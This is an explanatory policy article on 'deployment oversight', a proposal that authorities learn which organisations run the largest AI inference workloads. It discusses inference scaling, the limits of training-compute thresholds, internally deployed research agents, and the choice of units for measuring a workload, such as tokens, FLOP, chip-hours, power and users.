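# Deployment Oversight of AI: Tracking Who Runs the Largest Inference Workloads

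## Inference, training and the origin of the proposal

Deployment oversight is a proposal in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) under which public authorities would know which organisations run AI models at the largest scale. Most rules for advanced AI apply earlier, when a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute", to build a model, whatever happens to the model afterwards. The proposal originated in a 2024 footnote, and the few papers that have developed it since do not all define it the same way.

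### What the computing power does

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. The developer has the model predict each next token (a unit of text, often part of a word) in a huge body of text, and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Inference is running the trained model. Given a question, the model computes a likely next token, then the one after that, and its parameters don't change. Both training and inference run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, and engineers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

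Generating one answer takes almost no compute compared with training the model. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates trends in AI, includes a rough calculation. Developers at the time trained their models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so a thousand-token answer uses about one thirty-billionth of the compute of the training run. But OpenAI was then generating around 100 billion tokens a day, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. At that rate, inference would use as much compute as the training run in 300 days. Epoch AI calls the analysis naive. The token count is also now old, and the calculation assumes that one model served all the traffic.

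The hardware needed for inference also grows with the number of users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that a single copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Each copy can handle only a limited number of conversations at once, and people expect a reply within seconds, so a company with many users has to run many copies at the same time. A model in high demand therefore needs thousands of accelerators in specialised data centres. Over the life of a widely used model, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (*The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*).

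### How AI compute divides

The best recent figure for the division comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at a roughly even split between inference, for about a billion users, and research and development. In 2024, research and development took more. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute (which it spread over several years in its accounts). Inference was a little under a third of the total.

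Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, falls in between. Epoch AI's estimates, based on reports in the technology news site The Information, put its 2025 spending on training models at $4.1 billion and imply about $2.7 billion on inference, or 40 per cent of the combined total. The inference figure is uncertain because it comes from subtracting a reported gross margin of 40 per cent from a projected $4.5 billion in revenue, and treats the whole cost of serving customers as compute.

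A tradeoff between training and inference helps explain why they use similar amounts of compute. A developer can often get the same quality of output either by training more heavily or by using more compute on each answer (a practice known as inference scaling), so it rarely makes sense to put far less compute into one than the other.

"Training" is a loose label in these accounts. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces the released model is only the last step. Before it, companies use compute on experiments, on models they never release, and on generating synthetic data. Generating data means running a model, so some of what a company books as research is technically inference. A developer's spending on serving customers therefore doesn't cover all the inference it performs.

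Much higher figures for inference's share are still cited. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference, and they cited figures for three companies. At Google, inference took 60 per cent of the energy used for machine learning in each year from 2019 to 2021. The estimates for NVIDIA (80 to 90 per cent) and Amazon Web Services (AWS) (90 per cent) come from a 2021 paper. All of these figures predate ChatGPT, and they do not measure the same thing as the OpenAI figure, since a cloud company's machines also run inference for search, translation and voice recognition.

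No comparable estimate exists for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most AI compute probably had less than half of the world's working total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller language-model companies, to people running open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and to other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Epoch AI does not say how the rest splits between training and inference.

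### From the chip to the user

Several parties can be involved in running an AI model for a user. The chip owner has bought the hardware. The compute provider, often the same company, makes the hardware available, usually as a cloud service but sometimes only to its own AI division. The model provider offers access to a model through an app or a programming interface for other software. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations, and the user enters the prompt and reads the output.

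*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of a learner practising French on Duolingo Max, who is at the end of such a chain. Duolingo is the deployer. The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI developed and provided, and OpenAI rents most of its accelerators from cloud companies.

One company may hold several of these roles at once. OpenAI, for example, is both model provider and deployer for its chatbot, ChatGPT. The roles can also be split between companies. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft has hosted the model on its Azure cloud and sold access to it there. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI guesses that counting Microsoft's share of this work would raise OpenAI's compute by about a quarter, but says it is debatable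 whether the work should count as OpenAI's.

Which company is largest depends on whether one measures ownership or use. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it rents out much of this or uses it for other things. OpenAI may use the most. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (an NVIDIA accelerator that serves as a common yardstick) at the end of 2025, and the laboratory Google DeepMind 1.6 million, with margins of error wide enough to reverse the order. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. These estimates cover capacity for all purposes, including research and training, so they do not show who runs the most inference.

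### Why the existing rules start from training

Two training-compute thresholds have dominated the regulation of advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above the threshold had to notify the government of planned or ongoing training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025. GPT-4's training compute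 is above the European threshold and roughly a fifth of the general American one.

Before the order, as Sastry and colleagues describe, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the public did. Training compute offered a way to know sooner. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among its advantages that more of it generally makes a model more capable and that no developer can do without it. A developer can estimate the amount before a run begins, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Runs near the threshold are also so expensive that the rule does not affect universities, small firms or individual researchers. The article describes the number as a crude proxy for danger and recommends it as a filter that prompts a closer look.

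Neither the Act's threshold nor the order's depends on what happens once the model is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, describes current practice as "a governance of training" and lists both thresholds as not covering inference. Two models with the same training compute fall on the same side of each threshold even if one has a thousand users and the other a billion.

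### A footnote and its successors

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, described what governments could do by paying attention to compute. One benefit they name is visibility, meaning knowledge of which actors matter most to the development of frontier AI and, "to a lesser extent", to its deployment. They explain in a footnote that a single user can perform a good deal of inference on far less hardware than training requires, and that developers can often shrink a large model until it runs on ordinary machines. Compute governance will therefore be less effective for small deployments. They add that it can still help detect which actors "have and/or use the largest inference capacities", since those capacities may correlate with various risks and opportunities.

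That is the whole of the original proposal, with the caveats that the correlation only "may" hold and that the method works better on development. In the main text, the authors reject any regime that monitors only deployment. They doubt that a regulator could find every relevant copy of a model, and they note that a model can do harm out of proportion to the scale at which it is run. They also give no mechanism for carrying out the footnote's proposal. Of the four ways they discuss for governments to gain visibility, compulsory reporting by cloud providers and developers would fit best, but they frame it around large-scale training.

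Later in 2024, Stein and colleagues, who were interested in how AI affects society after release, drew up a table of data that governments could begin to request from companies. The first entry is the size of the user base, "including total inference volume", which they expected the companies hosting the models to supply. They thought this figure would help governments direct research to where AI use was growing, but noted that it was coarse and that a survey might do as well. Further entries break the volume down by industry and by region.

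Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that if developers were gaining less from ever-larger training runs and more from compute used to answer queries, a law that counted only training would miss the most capable systems. He suggested that cloud providers report very large inference spending to regulators, though he had some doubt about whether this would work. In September 2026, Ansari catalogued twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting inference.

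These authors want different information. The 2024 footnote concerns actors and their capacity, Stein and colleagues ask for volumes of use, and Caputo wants to identify particular bursts of spending on a particular model. An argument for tracking one of these does not necessarily support tracking the others, so the proposal needs a fixed definition before anyone can test it.

### What deployment oversight means

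Deployment oversight is a duty or practice by which authorities learn which organisations run the largest inference workloads. An inference workload is all the inference that one identified party runs, or that others run for it, over a stated period.

Under this definition, a workload belongs to a party rather than to a building or a model, so a company that spreads its work over four cloud providers and six models has one workload. The phrase "has run for it" includes inference on rented hardware. The period must be stated because the organisations with the largest totals for a day may differ from those with the largest totals for a year. Internal deployment also counts, as when a developer runs an unreleased model for its own engineers. Since the definition covers practices as well as duties, voluntary disclosure would qualify, as would a government's own estimates if they were good enough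 to identify the largest parties.

The definition covers only what an authority knows, not what it should do with that knowledge. This distinguishes deployment oversight from three activities that people easily confuse with it.

Moderation concerns what users ask and what models answer, so a person or program has to read the content. Model providers already do a good deal of moderation. Ansari records that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that the major providers filter or block some outputs as the model runs. Ranking workloads requires totals instead, and a provider that bills by the token already has to count tokens.

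Tracking the effects of released systems is much more ambitious. Stein and colleagues call this post-deployment monitoring, which combines information about where companies have built models into their products, how people use those products and what harm has followed. It might reveal, for instance, that many employers screen job applications with the same few systems, and that those systems discriminate. Inference volume is one input to such monitoring, but an authority with a perfect list of the largest workloads could still be unaware of the discrimination.

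The article on compute thresholds describes a framework from four US senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, under which developers above a compute threshold would need a licence before deploying a model. Deployment oversight doesn't require permission in advance. An organisation starts running its models, and an authority learns of the workload once it grows large enough.

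## The argument for tracking deployment

Sastry and colleagues gave one reason for watching the largest inference capacities, a possible correlation with risks and opportunities, and left it undeveloped. Later writers have supplied material for a fuller argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People can buy capability when they run a model, so training compute no longer fixes what a system can do.
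2. A model's effects grow with how much people run it.
3. Running a model at large scale takes hardware that few parties hold.
4. Rules based on training compute do not reveal who is running models at large scale.

Conclusion: authorities should know who runs the largest inference workloads.

### Buying capability at run time

Inference scaling, the practice of using more compute on each answer, takes three main forms. The simplest is longer reasoning. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries another approach when one fails. Each reasoning token, like any other, takes about two floating-point operations per model parameter, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025). A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer therefore uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that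 writes only the answer.

Another form is repeated sampling, in which software has the model attempt the same problem many times independently and then picks one of the results. If a program can check the results, as when code has to pass a set of tests, one success in a thousand attempts is enough. Otherwise the software has to take the most common answer or have a model choose one, and both methods are less reliable.

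The third form uses many agents in parallel. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and work through a task in many steps. One agent can divide a large job among others and combine their results. In *The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Caparelli Piochi points out that a single task may involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own long reasoning, and adds that the total can far exceed the compute that trained the model. That can easily be true of a popular product, but it is hard to believe of one task. Five hundred calls of 50,000 tokens each come to 25 million tokens, and it would take more than a million such tasks to match the compute of a training run on 10 trillion tokens.

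Earlier language models gained little from extra inference. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers, made models much better at using it, according to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

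In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated how much inference it takes to make up for less training. The analysis pools public test results and groups models by training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 per cent with 111,300 tokens of output. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, or about 14 times as many, to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which does not match the token counts. The token counts are interpolations between averages of the best runs, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

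### How far the substitution goes

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford has published the fullest analysis of what this means for regulation, first in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and eight months later, in milder terms, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP. Its effective training compute would rise from well below both the European and the American thresholds to well above them.

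Ruiloba Portilla finds a similar exchange rate between training and inference compute but doubts that it holds over such a wide range. In the test data, scores level off once a model has used enough tokens, and models with more training score higher at every token budget. This would mean that training compute still limits how high a model can score. But the data are limited and mostly cover science, mathematics and other questions with checkable answers. They also leave out repeated sampling, which is an obvious way to use 10,000 times as much compute. The number of tokens a model can use before its score peaks has also generally been growing.

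In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that the extent to which inference can replace training compute depends on the task. For most abilities, they estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference can replace about 100 times the training compute, and that the gains usually stop there. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that the gains continue up to 100,000 to a million times the normal inference, which can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. Their estimates and Ord's both draw on a 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

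Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways a developer could obtain a more capable model while staying below a training threshold: extensive fine-tuning, building on an existing model's knowledge, enlarging an existing model, and using more inference. The first three involve further training, which a carefully drafted rule could count, but extra inference adds no training compute. They recommend converting it into an equivalent amount of training and adding that to the model's total, though they see two difficulties. Extra inference makes every answer more expensive, so developers may have little reason to use it at scale. Regulators would also have to track hundreds of smaller models to find out which ones someone was running this way.

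Ord's deeper objection to counting inference towards the threshold is that the combined total would depend on how somebody was using the model, whereas the existing rules try to separate models that could be dangerous from models that could not. The same model might be above the threshold at one company and below it at another. Deployment oversight avoids this problem because it applies to organisations and doesn't need a fixed label for each model.

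The evidence therefore supports a moderate form of the premise. More compute at run time can add a good deal of capability, mainly on problems whose answers someone can check, but training still matters a great deal. *The Inference Gap* makes a stronger claim, that training compute and capability are no longer reliably linked. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the European threshold. The comparison shows that a model below the threshold could match a leading one. It does not show how much inference contributed, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers.

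### Capability per answer and total volume

Even a strong version of this premise gives only limited support to tracking the largest workloads. Suppose somebody gives a model 100,000 times the usual compute on one important problem, a multiplier Ord considers possible for a small number of tasks. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens, the scaled-up answer takes 100 million tokens. OpenAI was already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in 2024, so this answer would be a thousandth of one day's output and would not show up on a list of the largest workloads.

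*The Inference Gap* identifies three weaknesses in current rules: models below a threshold can match those above it, safety tests at a fixed inference budget miss what a model does with a larger one, and auditors often can't see or rely on the model's reasoning. It proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. An authority could have these declarations, test results and records without knowing how many people use the model. Total volume matters when a company offers many customers answers that use large reasoning budgets, because each answer takes so much compute.

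### Inference that trains the next model

Ord distinguishes between inference that a developer uses to serve requests and inference that it uses to train its next model. Extra inference for customers weakens the link between training compute and what a system can do. In his reading, inference used in training counts towards the European compute threshold for the new model. But the threshold requires oversight only when the developer places the model on the European market. Until then, a company could make its best models much more capable without anyone outside the company knowing.

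AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, shows how such training can work. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure then called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the program play better but took much more compute. The developers trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could play nearly as well without searching. They then repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the program with search was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, which is used for chess and Go players. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the network reached 3,055, the level of a professional.

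A developer could in principle do the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeating the process. Ord is unsure whether this would work outside fields where answers are easy to check, and wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory was known to have succeeded. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions have become more favourable, mainly because the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give very different rates. Nobody can tell from public data whether any company has made the process work.

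If one has, the inference involved would count toward its workload under the definition of deployment oversight, and might be very large even without customers. Ord himself suggests that companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. An authority would learn more about the danger from these disclosures than from the volume of inference, but it would be relying on the company's own assessment.

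### The argument from copies

Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can use to run the model once training ends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that these chips would be enough to run "millions" of copies at once. Ord calls the number of copies a key parameter for AI governance because it affects how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready.

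A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, so that its chips process 100 billion tokens a day. Since a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, the same chips could generate 300 billion tokens a day, or about 3.5 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 70,000 copies. In general:

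copies ≈ 3D / (T × r)

Here D is the number of training tokens, T is the length of the training run in seconds, and r is the number of tokens each copy writes per second. Model size cancels out because the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it both grow in proportion to its size.

The calculation assumes that the chips work as efficiently in inference as in training. At a tenth of that efficiency, the number of copies would be 7,000. Reaching Amodei's millions would require more training tokens, slower copies or more hardware than the training run used. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers increasingly train smaller models on more tokens than would be optimal for training alone, which increases the number of copies for a training run of a given length.

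Inference scaling has the opposite effect. If every task takes 100 times as much compute, the hardware in the example can handle 700 tasks at a time instead of 70,000. Ord therefore argues that a model whose ability comes from extra inference will have less immediate impact than one whose ability comes from training. The extra compute per task also means that the first two premises describe partly competing uses of compute. A company with a fixed amount of hardware can give better answers or more of them, and its total inference compute will be the same either way.

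The copies argument establishes only a capacity, which people still have to use for something. Goemans and colleagues describe some effects that depend on wide use. If one or a few models become dominant, a subtle flaw in them appears wherever they are used. If many agents trade in the same financial market, they may react to each other and set off a chain of failures. Testing a single copy would reveal neither problem. These are reasons to expect larger deployments to have larger effects on average, although a small deployment can do great harm and a very large one may do almost none.

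### Automated AI research

On the day training ends, the developer in the example could set all 70,000 copies to work on its own research rather than on serving customers. They could write code and run experiments to improve the next model, which might then do the same work better.

Many people inside the companies want a way to control how fast this happens. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison's weblog gives a later count of 1,324, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the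 tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which the world currently lacks, according to the letter. Fortune (2026) describes the letter as careful and slightly vague, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes that it does not call for a stop or a pause.

In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the signatories present their request as building on existing work to monitor releases of frontier models. Monitoring releases is a poor way to follow automated research, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The signatories do not specify what the new tools would measure. A few weeks earlier, Goemans and colleagues had called for better metrics of capability gains from outside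 the base model, including gains from inference. But they were concerned with what systems can do and did not propose a measure of research use.

Inference is a natural thing to measure because agents use tokens whatever they are working on, and the company running them can count those tokens. An authority would need to know how much inference the company used on its own research, since even a large increase in the use of agents for research could be hard to notice in the company's total. OpenAI's inference in 2025, for example, served about a billion users. The authority would also need to look beyond inference, because agents doing AI research start training runs.

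The best argument for including internal deployment in the definition is probably that outsiders can't easily see it. The public can see that ChatGPT exists and is popular, but has little way of knowing how many agents a company has working on its next model.

### Who holds the hardware

Whether tracking is feasible depends on how much hardware deployment requires. If a few ordinary computers could run a model for millions of people, no authority could hope to find everyone doing it. Many organisations can afford the few dozen chips needed to run one copy of a large model, but few can match the scale of the largest users, such as OpenAI with its 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

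Because such users rent most of their hardware, authorities might learn about them from the companies that own it. Ansari cites Lennart Heim and others, who argue that compute providers can keep records on large training customers and verify what they are doing. Ansari thinks the argument also applies to inference. The same companies do both kinds of work. But a training customer is usually easy to identify and commits to a long job, whereas inference consists of a large number of small requests, many of them from other software. Ansari concludes that nobody has yet worked out how to apply the idea in practice.

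Ord, who has done the most to establish that capability can come from inference, is more doubtful that authorities could track it. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but inference can run in many smaller data centres, and more companies can supply it. He therefore expects know-your-customer rules, data-centre monitoring and export controls on chips to become less effective as inference grows in importance.

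His point is less damaging for the very largest users, because a company that spreads its work over twenty data centres still has to pay for all the hardware. Dispersal would make the most difference among smaller users, the companies that each run a moderately large workload on someone else's chips. It is uncertain how many of these an authority could see, because there is no estimate of how the world's inference divides among the parties that run it.

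### Training thresholds as a first filter

Neither the European nor the American threshold covers inference, and Ansari finds that the emerging British code of practice for frontier AI doesn't cover it either. Caputo describes a second trigger in President Biden's order, for data centres able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The government could have learned from it who had a large cluster, but not how much inference anyone was running on it. In Europe, according to Ord, the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. This requirement concerns what a model can do with more compute per answer, not how many answers it gives.

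A training rule can still provide a decent guess at which organisations run the most inference. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the European threshold at the end of 2024, and most people would probably start with the developers of those models. The guess would leave out cloud companies that host other developers' models and businesses that run open-weight models for themselves. It also wouldn't show how large each workload was, or whether it was growing.

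Caputo argues that European regulators already rely on guesses about which models matter. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, but it first has to know that the model deserves attention. That is manageable while a few well-known companies lead the field. If reasoning allows many more to reach the frontier, these guesses will no longer be enough. Knowing who runs the largest workloads would give the Commission another way to look for such models.

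Defenders of thresholds reply that training compute still works as a first filter. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the models with the most training remain the best at any inference budget. Ord warned in February 2025 that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach. In October he wrote that this did not necessarily mean regulators should abandon it, since the most capable models would probably still be those with a lot of training compute. He suggests that regulators could lower the threshold for models that developers have prepared for heavy inference, or rely more on capability tests with a generous inference budget. Goemans and colleagues likewise want to keep the existing rules about models and add to them.

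This reply is convincing on the question of which models to test before release. It has little bearing on deployment oversight, which concerns who is running models and how much. A regulator could keep the thresholds as they are and still want this information.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The case for tracking deployment would hold even if extra inference compute did nothing to improve a model's answers. A company handling a billion conversations a day would still affect far more people than one handling a thousand, and training thresholds would still not distinguish between them. Inference scaling makes tracking somewhat more urgent, particularly where companies use it to build their next models, but it is a better argument for testing models at realistic inference budgets than for ranking organisations by volume.

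The argument depends mostly on the claims that effects grow with use and that training rules do not show who is using models most. The second claim is close to certain, though a well-informed official could guess many of the names. The first is plausible as a general tendency, but the copies argument supports only a claim about capacity. The concentration of hardware makes the information practical to collect, probably for the largest users and less clearly for the rest, but it is not a reason to want the information.

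The argument also needs an assumption that the four premises do not contain. The premises describe how AI is developing, but the conclusion is about what authorities should do. It follows only if an authority would use a list of the largest workloads well enough to justify the cost of collecting it. The authority might, for instance, test the most heavily used models first, or ask questions when a developer's internal use suddenly doubled. Without the staff or powers to do such things, it would get little use from the list even if all four premises were true.

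## How to measure the size of an inference workload

An authority that wants to know who runs the largest inference workloads has to decide how to measure size. It could measure tokens, operations, hours of chip time, electricity, copies of a model running at once, users or money. A company can rank high on one of these and low on another, and converting between them requires information that companies often keep private. To see how these measures relate, suppose a service runs a model with 100 billion active parameters and processes 1 trillion tokens a day.

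### One service by seven measures

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, since providers already bill by them. The total rises when more people use a service and when answers get longer. It doesn't show how much computation each token took, which depends mainly on the model.

To get from tokens to operations, one can use the rule from Ellis-Mohr and colleagues of about two operations per parameter. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these models the calculation should include only the active parameters, meaning the ones that help process a given token. The example service therefore performs:

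2 × 100 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day

After 50 days the total is 10^25 FLOP, the same number as the European training threshold.

Total FLOP over a stated period is the most direct measure of how much computing a party has done, and an authority can add it up across different models and chips. But providers don't normally meter it, so someone has to estimate it from tokens or chip time. The total also doesn't show whether the service produced a few very long answers or many short ones.

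Chip time can be calculated from the number of operations. If the work is spread evenly over the day, the service performs 2.3 × 10^18 operations a second. At an assumed 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second per accelerator, it needs about 11,600 accelerators, or 278,000 accelerator-hours a day. The assumed rate is well below an accelerator's theoretical maximum because chips doing inference spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Cloud companies rent chips by the hour and keep records of the hours rented. But a rented chip may be idle or doing something other than inference, and a new chip can do as much work in an hour as an old one does in several.

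If we also assume that each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts of electrical power, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the service uses about 17 megawatts. Power is a useful measure because a utility company records it independently of the AI company, but a meter on a building can't separate inference from training, or one tenant's work from another's.

A rule that counted the instances running at once would have to define "instance", which could mean a single conversation or agent. The service processes 11.6 million tokens a second. If all of these are output and each conversation or agent receives 50 tokens a second, about 230,000 of them are active at once. But an engineer might use "instance" to mean one copy of the model's parameters loaded onto a group of chips. If each copy uses 30 chips, there are only about 390 instances, each handling about 600 conversations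 or agents.

User counts are easy to understand, and European law already uses them to identify the largest online platforms, but they don't show how much inference each user accounts for. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day could have 100 million users who each account for 10,000 tokens, or 100,000 programmers whose agents each process 10 million. A thousand engineers running agents on a developer's own research would barely affect a user count. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that monthly users of Google's Gemini app grew by 54 per cent in a year, while the tokens that customers processed through Google's programming interfaces more than quadrupled. The app and the interfaces are different products, so this comparison only loosely indicates how far users and tokens can diverge.

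Counting requests has a similar weakness. Rijo cites an estimate from the measurement company Comscore that ChatGPT received 50 per cent and Gemini 30 per cent of American prompts to seven AI assistants in June 2026. These shares don't measure how much computation each assistant used, because one prompt may be a short question and another may keep an agent busy for hours.

Spending can mean what customers pay or what the computing costs. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the service's customers pay $2 million a day. At an assumed rent of $2 per accelerator-hour, the hardware costs about $560,000 a day. Auditors check financial figures, which makes them more trustworthy than most alternatives. But users of a free service pay nothing, and a developer that runs its own model on its own chips may not record a price for the computing.

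### Capacity, use and peaks

The figure of 11,600 accelerators holds only if demand is the same at every hour. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, the company needs about 23,000, and on average half of them are idle or free for other work. An authority that counted all the accelerators the company holds would therefore get twice the number used for inference on average.

President Biden's order also measured capacity, setting its data-centre trigger at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. If each accelerator in the example has a maximum of 10^15 operations a second, the 23,000 together reach 2.3 × 10^19, less than a quarter of the trigger. The company could therefore serve 1 trillion tokens a day from a single building without the order applying to it.

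Capacity is still worth measuring because it limits how large a workload a company could start at short notice. A developer with a lot of idle hardware could begin a huge internal workload overnight, and records of past use would not show that this was possible. Capacity also changes slowly, because a company has to buy or rent the chips.

A monthly total can also hide a short burst. Suppose another company processes 30 trillion tokens a month with the same model, but all in three days. It uses the same 8.3 million or so accelerator-hours a month as the example service, but during those three days it runs about 116,000 accelerators, ten times as many as the example service.

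An authority would want to know total use if it is interested in how much a product affects the public, and peak use if it is concerned about how many agents a developer can set to work on a problem at the same time. A company that logs its use by the hour can report both with little extra work.

### Why tokens are not interchangeable

Suppose the example service switches to a model with 10 billion active parameters. It still processes 1 trillion tokens a day, but each token takes a tenth of the compute, so it needs about 1,160 accelerators instead of 11,600. Two companies with equal token counts could differ just as much in how much compute they use.

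Models divide text differently, so a paragraph may be 100 tokens in one model and 130 in another. Some models also write long chains of reasoning that users never see. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that Hunyuan 3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, recorded 68 times as many tokens in its first week as its predecessor. The increase could have come from more users, longer reasoning, more agents or all of these.

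Even for a single model, the compute per token varies. The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out most of the cost of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier text in its context. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a fuller formula:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2Ldc

Here N is the number of active parameters, L the number of layers, d the width of the attention step and c the number of tokens in the context. Suppose the model in the example has 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds 1 per cent to the compute. With 100,000 tokens it doubles the compute, and with a million it raises it to eleven times the simple estimate. The increase would be smaller in models whose attention takes less compute, but an agent reading a large body of code can still use much more compute per token than a chatbot.

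Caching has the opposite effect. At each step of an agent's work, the software sends the model the history of the task again. The provider can store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and reuse them. An agent that takes 20 steps with a 50,000-token history sends a million tokens, but the model may have to process only a small fraction of them from scratch. If three quarters of the tokens in the example came from a cache and required negligible computation, the service would perform 5 × 10^22 FLOP a day and take 200 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, rather than 50.

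An authority that collected token counts would therefore need separate figures for new input, cached input and output, broken down by model. It would also need the number of active parameters in each model, which many developers treat as a trade secret. The provider could instead convert the tokens to FLOP itself and report only the result, but then the authority would have to trust the provider's arithmetic or find a way to check it.

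### A trigger based on the model's own training

Caputo compares a model's inference compute with the compute that trained it, which avoids choosing an absolute number. Developers keep closed models on servers, so the inference happens in the cloud. He suggests making cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure responsible for noticing when the compute used for a model's inference exceeds its training compute by a set margin. Unless someone had authorised the use or a trusted party was responsible for it, the companies would report it to regulators, who could then investigate what the compute was for. Caputo doesn't specify the margin or the period over which inference would be counted.

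A token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so a model of any size has used as much compute for inference as for training once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

Suppose the model in the example took 10^25 FLOP to train, which corresponds to about 17 trillion training tokens. The service as a whole will have used that much compute on inference after 50 trillion tokens, or 50 days. If the threshold were twice the training compute, the service would take 100 days to reach it.

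A customer with 1 per cent of the traffic, or 10 billion tokens a day, would need 5,000 days, almost 14 years, to use 50 trillion tokens. By then, probably nobody will be using the same model. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) describes a business of about this size, a data services company in Guizhou province that was using nearly 12 billion tokens a day in April 2026, up from less than 3 billion in early January. At the April rate, the company would need more than 11 years to reach the same total.

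A single job is even less likely to exceed the threshold. An answer that uses 100 million tokens, 100,000 times the normal amount, takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP on this model, or 1/500,000 of the training compute.

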